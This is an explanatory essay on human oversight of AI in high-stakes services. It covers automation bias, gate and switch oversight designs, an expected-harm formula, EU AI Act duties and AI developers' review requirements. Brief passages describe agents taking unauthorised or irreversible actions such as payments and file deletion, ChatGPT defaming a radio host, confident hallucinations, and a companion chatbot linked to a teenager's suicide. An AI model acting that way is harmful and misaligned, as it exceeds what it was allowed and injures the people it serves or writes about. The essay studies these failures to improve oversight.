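# Human oversight of AI in medicine, finance and other high-stakes services

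## What human oversight of AI means

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm from its use. A doctor oversees AI software when she reads a discharge letter it wrote, corrects it and signs it. A bank's risk officer oversees a lending model when he watches its monthly error figures and can switch the model off. The idea is older than AI. Engineers and psychologists studied it in control rooms and aircraft cockpits decades before lawmakers wrote it into statutes.

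A sign-off is a qualified professional's approval, under their own name, of a specific AI output before it takes effect. A language model can write a soft-drink slogan for an advertising agency or a dosage instruction for a child's antibiotic within seconds, in equally clear and confident English. The copywriter can judge the slogan by taste and request another if it is weak. But a misplaced decimal point in the dosage instruction can mean ten times the intended dose, and the parent who reads the label usually has no way to tell. Someone has to check the instruction first, which could be the prescriber, the pharmacist or the company that built the software. Regulators in medicine, finance and law often assign such checks to a qualified professional.

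### Fluent errors, drafts and actions

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. Large language models, which generate text, learn from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Further training steers them toward answers that people rate highly. Neither step guarantees that what they write is true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the resulting "hallucinations" as inaccurate or fabricated content presented as fact.

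Part of the cause is how developers score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student facing a hard exam. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a one-in-four chance of being right scores a quarter of a point on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Training for high scores therefore favours guessing. If the test deducted half a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose an eighth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues want the dominant tests rescored so that they stop penalising uncertainty.

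People who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the model learns to produce such answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Because the proof covers every conceivable question, we can learn little from it about how often a given model gets a paediatric dose wrong. The same review also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Error rates can therefore fall a long way, but the remaining errors read like the correct text around them. Mitchell and colleagues report studies in which users took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

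What a person has to check also depends on whether the software drafts text or takes actions. A drafting assistant returns text that has no effect until someone uses it. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, often through other software. Given access to a clinic's systems, it might look up the patient, write the instruction and send it to the pharmacy. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the overseer's job has grown. With older predictive systems, the overseer judged a single output, such as a risk score. Generative systems produce long texts that often have no single correct answer to compare them with. Agents add a stream of intermediate plans and actions, produced faster than anyone can review them, and some of those actions, such as deleting a file or making an unauthorised payment, are hard to undo. A draft can be reviewed before it is used, but somebody has to decide where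 an agent should pause for review. Many agents stop to ask the user for permission, but users who see the request repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Monitoring and intervening

The fullest recent account of oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but it isn't deliberate oversight because nobody assigned, trained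 or equipped her to do it.

Gaube and colleagues use a head CT scan as an example. Software examines the scan for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the images and the highlighted regions and decides what to do. This work makes up what they call the task layer. In the surrounding oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the system's performance. One person can work in both layers. A radiologist who uses the tool to reach a diagnosis is also overseeing it when she spots a false alarm and overrides it.

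Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, by what the overseer looks at and can change:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report for one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how staff use the tool.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order that the model be retrained.

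The division matters in practice because some faults show up at only one level. If the software gradually went from missing two bleeds in a hundred to missing four, a radiologist reading one scan at a time would probably never notice, but an audit of several months' scans might reveal the change. Responses also differ by level. In the CT example, the radiologist changes one report, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

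Gaube and colleagues set out three standards for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over safely when the software fails or meets a scan it cannot handle. The next is error detection, which requires the radiologist to recognise that a plausible output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The highest is synergy, in which people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that person and machine together outperform either one by itself. A radiologist who overrode every output would let no machine error through, but she would also discard every correct finding, which would make the tool useless.

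Either monitoring or intervention can fail while the other works. Overseers may lack the relevant information, overlook it or misread it, and even when they read it correctly, they may lack the authority, skill or time to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar test from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see the risk, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion or alcohol can impair) and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which domain experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has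 the necessary time, information, competence and authority, and a rule requiring a signature does not by itself provide any of these.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group wrote in 2019, name three approaches to oversight. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts by itself and can step in. A human in command decides what the system is for and whether to use it at all.

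Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two by whether the output would still take effect if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a gate and stands in the loop. If it would, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run. For example, a pharmacist is a gate if an antibiotic instruction waits on her screen until she clicks "approve". She is a switch if the instruction goes out after ten minutes unless she stops it. Her screen may look almost the same in both cases, but in the second the label prints unchecked if she is at lunch. Baum and Laux argue convincingly that the person's role differs in kind between these two designs, whereas older scales of automation put them on neighbouring rungs, as though the second merely gave the machine a little more authority.

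An overseer on the loop can intervene at different times. They may watch live and stop a particular output, or review logs each week, which is too late to change the outputs reviewed but can improve later ones. They may also set limits in advance, such as barring the system from issuing any instruction for infants. Baum and Laux think advance limits may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

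In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the three approaches to levels of risk, with examples from clinical trials. Software that processes reports of non-serious side effects can run with a human on the loop, who handles the cases it flags as difficult. Software that screens volunteers for eligibility needs a human in the loop. They prescribe a human in command for software that predicts safety risks, meaning a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects each recommendation. By Baum and Laux's test, though, that researcher is just another gate. The term "in command" is more useful for decisions about the whole system, such as the clinical lead's decision to suspend the CT tool.

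People disagree about whether sign-off counts as oversight. Baum and Laux treat the approver as part of the process, because it cannot run without one, and reserve "oversight" for someone who can watch and correct the process from outside. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view of routine approvals. In the Dagstuhl framework, however, which Baum and Laux co-wrote, a radiologist who corrects an individual report is performing real-time oversight. This is compatible with their narrower definition because, as they note, one person can hold both roles. They add that the combination is awkward, since someone who helps produce a decision is less able to criticise it from a distance, and they recommend a second, independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level. In everyday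 usage, people call mandatory sign-off a form of oversight, which does no harm as long as nobody takes the signature as proof of meaningful review.

In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all participants agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move toward a human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at first and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In a defence case, national law ruled out that step, however capable the technology became.

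Sign-off is also only one form of assurance, meaning the practices that give grounds for trusting a system in a given use. Others include testing before release, monitoring after it, and documentation. Testing the model on a thousand past prescriptions gives an estimate of how often it errs, but cannot identify which of tomorrow's instructions will be wrong. The pharmacist's sign-off applies to each individual instruction. A later audit can show whether she has been catching the errors or approving them, and she and the auditor can use documentation to learn where the system tends to fail. Gaube and colleagues place oversight inside a larger scheme of risk management, since it cannot deal with every risk.

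### From control rooms to statutes

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, and doubts about it are almost as old. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the use of force, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the classic problems with human oversight of automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. The operator is badly placed to do either. Skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the plant fails and the job calls for more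 skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in to an emergency has no such time. Monitoring is also difficult, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log was a standard remedy, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

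Bainbridge's deepest objection was that operators may not know enough to check the computer. A company installs it because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is making them well. How far this objection applies to generative AI depends on the task. A pharmacist can check a drafted dose against the prescription and a reference book, an independent standard that Bainbridge's operator often lacked. The objection is much stronger for a long diagnostic summary drawn from hundreds of pages of records, because checking it properly could take as long as writing it.

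In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, often because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the people who must supervise it, and is a failure of designers and managers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of the first two. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

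In the same decade, researchers studying flight automation named one form of misuse automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, separated two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a pharmacist overlooks a drug interaction that the software failed to flag. In a commission error, people follow the machine's advice against better evidence, for instance by approving a suggested dose that is too high for the child's recorded weight.

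Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how researchers produced both errors in the laboratory. Eighty students flew simulated missions, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Even so, the aided students missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. The aided students did score better across the whole task.

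Alberdi (2009), drawing partly on a health-care case study, objected that terms like "over-reliance" misdescribe what happens when people miss a system's errors. Several different mechanisms can lead to the same missed error, and training or new procedures do not address all of them. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that the more work people delegate to agents, the less they practice the judgment they need to supervise them.

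Lawmakers turned to oversight later. The European guidelines of 2019 listed human agency and oversight among seven principles, which the EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* describes as non-binding. Article 14 of the Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes effective oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, those whose intended use places them in a class with special obligations. Standards bodies have been working out the details. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), equates oversight with human control and monitoring. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards organisations, sets out terminology and requirements, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The British version, BSI's *BS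 EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared as a draft on 30 July 2026. The European draft is not specific to any sector, so each profession and its regulators are largely left to decide what a competent check of a prescription or a loan decision involves.

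## Why creative uses are ranked below medical and financial ones

An advertising agency can print a soft-drink slogan without consulting a licensed professional, while a dosage instruction usually needs a pharmacist's or prescriber's approval. The same language model could make mistakes equally often in both jobs, so the case for treating them differently has to rest on the effects of a mistake and who can notice it.

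### The argument for the ranking

The first reason for ranking creative uses lower is that their mistakes do less harm. A bad slogan for a drink wastes some of the client's money or slightly reduces sales, while a tenfold overdose can kill a child, and a family wrongly refused a mortgage can lose the house they were about to buy. The difference in harm is hard to dispute in typical cases.

Creative output is also easy to discard. A copywriter might ask for thirty slogans, delete twenty-nine and lose only a few minutes, because a draft affects no one while she is deciding. A loan refusal or a medicine label affects someone as soon as it goes out. A slogan is harder to withdraw once it is printed on a million cans, but by then the client will have read it too.

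The third premise is that creative work has no single correct answer. Two good copywriters can disagree about a slogan without either being mistaken, so a licensed reviewer would have no standard to check it against, whereas a child's dose has a correct range for a given drug, age and weight. But the premise covers only matters of taste, and creative work can also include factual claims, such as "sugar-free" on a can. In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, generally requires a qualified principal at the firm to approve advertisements aimed at retail investors before they run, because a misleading claim can cost readers their savings.

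The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, that the person who asks for a creative output can judge it, whereas the parent reading the antibiotic label cannot judge the dose. Economists call services such as medical care credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. A borrower whose income the software misreads sees even less, because he receives a refusal and probably never learns of the mistake.

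Finally, the harm to a patient or borrower may be permanent. An overdose can cause kidney damage that nobody can undo. A bank can reverse a mistaken mortgage refusal, but if that takes three months, the seller may have accepted another offer.

Professional review supplies the judgment that patients and borrowers cannot, and because professionals' time is expensive, it makes sense to spend it on them before spending it on copywriters. The argument assumes that the person judging the output is also the person a bad output would harm. That is roughly true of a copywriter and her client but not of a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, and several of the best objections to the ranking start from cases like hers.

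### Expected harm

A short formula captures most of this reasoning. The expected harm H from a batch of outputs is

H = N × p × (1 − d) × L

where N is the number of outputs and p is the error rate, the share that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The chance that the recipient notices an error before it does harm is d, so 1 − d is the share of errors that get through. L is the average loss from each error that gets through.

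Suppose a model writes 10,000 slogans and 10,000 dosage instructions. A slogan counts as wrong if it makes a false claim or repeats a competitor's line. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Slogans | Dosage instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Chance the recipient notices (d) | 95% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 140 |
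| Average loss per error (L) | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm (H) | $5,000 | $1,400,000 |

The model is equally reliable in both jobs, but fourteen times as many errors go uncaught in the dosage instructions, and each does twenty times as much harm. The expected harm is therefore 280 times as great.

By the same figures, the expected harm is 50 cents per slogan and $140 per dosage instruction. If a professional's check costs $5, checking every slogan would cost $50,000 and prevent at most $5,000 of harm. Checking the dosage instructions pays for itself if it prevents about 4% of the harm, which even a distracted reviewer should manage.

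But the conclusion depends on the error rate, p. If a better model cut the error rate for dosage instructions a hundredfold, to 0.02%, expected harm would fall to $1.40 per instruction, and a $5 check on each one would cost more than it could save. Anyone who still wanted universal sign-off would then have to argue that the estimates of p, d or L are unreliable, or that the formula omits something important.

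The formula leaves out how losses are distributed. An average loss of $10,000 across 140 errors could mean 140 moderate injuries, or 139 harmless mistakes and one that costs $1.4 million, and a regulator could reasonably treat those cases differently. The formula also ignores whether errors occur together, though one software fault could put the same wrong dose on the label of every child under ten kilograms. Because d describes only the recipient, the formula also omits harm to third parties who never see the output.

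The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea of risk. Article 3(2), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 7(2), as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, lists the criteria the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk class. Several match the formula. How widely people use the system is N, while how intense the harm could be and whether it can be reversed both bear on L. An imbalance of knowledge between the deployer and the person affected would lower d.

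The Commission must also consider whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, and how much good the system does, which a formula for harm ignores. It may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse, even if a technical fix exists. A discriminatory loan refusal therefore does not count as easy to reverse just because the bank can reopen it.

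### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with only disclosure duties, and then everything else, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes as not regulated by the Act. A system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, while a chatbot that helps someone write a poem belongs near the bottom.

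Credit scoring is classed as high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists uses in eight areas. The duties for these uses start to apply in December 2027. One entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, not companies) or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It therefore excludes a company's loan application. Another entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It excludes car insurance, although a pricing error there can also hurt a household. No entry mentions fiction, music or advertising as such.

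Most high-risk medical software falls into that class by a separate route, through product-safety law. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. These laws include the ones on medical devices. Software for detecting bleeding on head CT scans would normally qualify, while a hospital's email assistant would not. Annex III adds a few medical uses, such as triage of emergency patients.

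*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component in July 2026. Functions that serve only to assist users or improve efficiency or convenience no longer count, even inside a regulated product. Under the amended Article 6, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its maker calls it.

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out of the class if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

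- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming loan documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording of a loan officer's letter.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

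These exemptions are not available to systems that profile people. In EU data-protection law, profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation by automated processing of personal data, which is more or less what credit scoring does. So a lender can exempt software that files applications, but probably not software that scores applicants. A provider who relies on an exemption must document the reasoning before launch and register the system.

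The scope of these exemptions is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May 2026, over three months after the Act's deadline. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

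Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. Without that rule, a bank could avoid the high-risk duties by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal.

The draft also classifies general-purpose systems by their intended purpose, which the European Commission infers from everything the provider publishes, including advertisements and usage policies. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Read literally, this could put general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in the high-risk class, because their makers allow medical and credit uses if a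 person reviews the result. The final guidelines will need to be clearer about this, since an assistant used only to write poems could otherwise be subject to the same rules as a credit-scoring system.

Article 50(4) sets lighter disclosure rules for creative work. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. A deepfake is realistic image, audio or video content that could pass as a genuine record of existing people, places or events. If it is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough, such as a line in a film's credits. A cartoon dragon needs no disclosure under this paragraph because nobody would think it was real.

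The same paragraph requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore omit the label if an editor reviews the text and takes responsibility for it, but a lender with a high-risk scoring system needs human oversight even if it discloses that it uses AI. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidance on the disclosure duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before those duties began to apply.

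### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

AI developers make much the same distinction in their contracts with users, and they have revised it recently. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, a qualified person must meaningfully review a "High-risk AI Recommendation" before anyone delivers it as advice to an individual or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, the authority to change it, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved.

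The policy lists eleven areas. The medical entry covers diagnosis and any change to a treatment, including the dose. Other entries cover personalised investment and tax advice, loan decisions, and insurance pricing. The list is wider than Annex III in places, since it includes every kind of insurance and the choice of specific investments. Annex III often permits the use of AI for decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, subject to high-risk duties, but Anthropic prohibits this use even with review.

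The exclusions track expected harm fairly closely. Review is unnecessary for general information, internal drafting, and business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. Where the law allows, it is also unnecessary for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. A mistake in these decisions costs the insurer money, and the insurer is well placed to notice it. Partial payments and loan approvals do not qualify for this exception. Anthropic gives no reason for leaving out loan approvals, but an obvious one is that a loan the borrower should never have received can ruin him.

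For machinery, the policy calls for a human on the loop. If a model controls equipment that could injure someone, such as a vehicle or a device that adjusts a drug dose, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. A controller independent of the model must also enforce limits on things like speed or dose. The policy relies on these safeguards because approving each movement of a robot arm would be impractical.

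OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain two rules. Customers may not build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as credit, insurance and medicine, without human review. The test is whether an action materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests.

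The first rule has become more precise. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quoted an earlier version that barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. The new wording targets people who build tools for others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is clearly not breaking it. But OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement, and the need for a licence varies by jurisdiction. Anthropic's list of tasks gives a hospital more guidance.

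Anthropic has also changed the scope of its rules. Its earlier *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual, so they cover a bank that uses Claude internally to refuse loans. Anthropic described most of the changes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) as clarifications. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses.

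Neither company asks for a qualified reviewer for stories, pictures or songs as such. Both control creative work by prohibiting some kinds of it. Anthropic, for example, bans sexually explicit content and impersonation, though its impersonation rule allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

The companies enforce these private rules by monitoring use and suspending accounts. They also have an interest in writing them. Bloomberg Government's article describes such terms as a way for developers to shift responsibility to users. The distinction between creative uses and medical or financial ones may still be sound, but a clause requiring professional review is weak evidence that the review takes place.

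### Hard cases

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of the grave harm a creative tool can do. The European Union describes non-consensual intimate material as a form of sexual violence that can cause serious and lasting psychological harm to the people depicted. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban puts these image generators in the Act's top risk level, above credit scoring.

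Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban and that the Council and the Parliament each added a version. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) show that governments were divided in February 2026. Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting, and Belgium and Slovenia backed the aim with reservations. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions at that stage because they could delay the rest of the law.

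The ban leaves room for art by excluding cartoonish bodies, people who cannot be identified, and non-realistic artistic nudes. A company that sells an image generator breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce prohibited material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, but not having a qualified person review each image.

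That omission makes sense because sign-off catches mistakes, and a sexual deepfake is usually what its maker intended, so p in the formula would be close to zero. Raising d would not help either, since a viewer who knows that the video is fake can still humiliate the woman in it. Such deepfakes disprove the claim that creative uses are harmless, but they do little to weaken the narrower claim that professional review belongs in medicine and finance.

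Defamation is harder to fit into the ranking, because it can result from an honest error. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked, found the claim was false and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. In the formula, d was high. Had Riehl published the claim, his readers would have had no easy way to spot the error, and Walters would have borne the loss.

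Factual writing about real people, such as a biography or a news report, can do as much damage as a wrong credit score. It needs closer checking by a competent person than a slogan does, as newspaper editors have long known. OpenAI bans using its services for defamation, and Anthropic bans creating deceptive or misleading information about a person, but these bans do not catch innocent mistakes. Anthropic no longer lists journalism as high-risk, so catching them falls to editors, and Article 50(4) encourages editorial review but does not require it.

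Companion chatbots raise a different problem because harm can build up over months without any single message being clearly wrong. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in role-play with its chatbots, died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. A lonely teenager is poorly equipped to judge how such conversations affect him, so the assumption that users can assess creative output does not hold here. No reviewer could approve every line of a private conversation, and few people would want one to. It is more practical to monitor for signs of crisis and limit use by minors. OpenAI prohibits sexual or violent role-play with minors, and Anthropic bans erotic chats and requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

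In streaming fraud, the harm comes almost entirely from the number of plays. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. They put his royalties at more than $10 million, which is less than a cent per play. Each song was harmless, so having a music critic review them would not have protected the artists whose share of the royalties shrank. It is more useful to check for fake listeners.

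Hospitals and banks do plenty of work that needs no professional review. A hospital can use AI to draft a canteen menu, and a bank can use it to tidy the minutes of a meeting. Anthropic's exclusions and Article 6(3) both allow this. The difficult tasks are those that come just before a decision. If software summarises a patient's records for a doctor and leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor may sign a dangerous prescription that looks consistent with the summary. Anthropic excludes internal summaries that are not the final recommendation and relies on the doctor's review of that recommendation, but the review will catch the omission only if the doctor goes back to the records.

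### Function and consequence, or a fixed list

These cases support the reply that how strictly a use is treated should depend on its function and consequences, not its sector or genre. A hospital canteen menu would then be low-risk, and an investment advertisement would be high-risk even if written in verse. The principle is right, and existing rules already partly follow it. The AI Act's rules depend on intended purpose, OpenAI's on material effects on a person, and Anthropic's on how people use its products, with no blanket ban on any industry. Banks grade their models by materiality, and Utah requires more evidence for riskier uses in its prescription pilots.

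Regulators still use lists because consequences are hard to know in advance. A small lender can look up "creditworthiness" in Annex III in a minute, but estimating d and L for its own customers would take data it probably lacks. It would also have a reason to underestimate them, since low estimates would spare it the cost of compliance. A fixed list gives it less room to do so, but fits some borderline cases badly. Annex III, for example, omits car insurance.

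A reasonable compromise is to presume that listed uses are high-risk and let providers show otherwise, which is roughly how Article 6(3) works. Its weakness is that a provider can argue a harmless system out of the class, but the Commission can add a new use only if it falls within one of Annex III's eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Companion chat mostly falls outside all eight. Unless a particular chatbot breaks one of the Act's bans, such as the one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, bringing it under the high-risk duties would probably take new legislation, however strong the evidence of harm.

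## What the law requires of the person who oversees

Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how people oversee high-risk AI systems. It mostly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Article 26 covers whom the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, must assign to oversee the system.

### What the provider must build in

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It has to cover the intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells software for recommending insulin doses for adults should probably expect that some ward will use it for a teenager.

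Providers can build a safeguard into the product where technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The insulin software might block a dose until someone enters the patient's current weight. The provider might also instruct the hospital to have a second pharmacist check any dose above a certain size. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

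The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
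- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

A nurse overseeing the insulin software would need to know, for instance, that it performs badly in patients with kidney failure. If the screen shows "85%", she has to know whether that is the software's confidence in its blood-sugar forecast or the chance that the dose is safe. She also needs a way to enter her own dose. If the software drives a pump, pressing the stop button must not leave the pump running at its last setting.

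The wording gives providers some leeway, since they must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The standard for automation bias is also modest because it requires only awareness, and a nurse who knows that people over-rely on software can still over-rely on it herself.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to sign off on each output. An overseer can have all five abilities while on the loop, monitoring the system and intervening when needed. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate. A hospital that makes a doctor approve every insulin dose therefore does more than Article 14 requires,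 though the rules on prescribing may well require it.

### What the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions limit each pharmacist to reviewing a hundred doses a shift, a hospital that assigns a pharmacist three hundred is breaking the instructions and probably the law.

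Without such an instruction, the Act sets no figure for time and doesn't mention it. Deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources. "Support" presumably includes enough time to do the job, since even a trained and fully authorised pharmacist can achieve little without it, but a court or regulator will have to decide whether it does.

Other duties in Article 26 would help someone check whether the oversight is working. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use of the system endangers people, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. Banks can fulfill the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent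 overseers.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI relaxed a related duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Under the amended Article 4, they must take measures to support that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter, so while a hospital can give its receptionists a short online course, the person who oversees the insulin software must be competent to do so.

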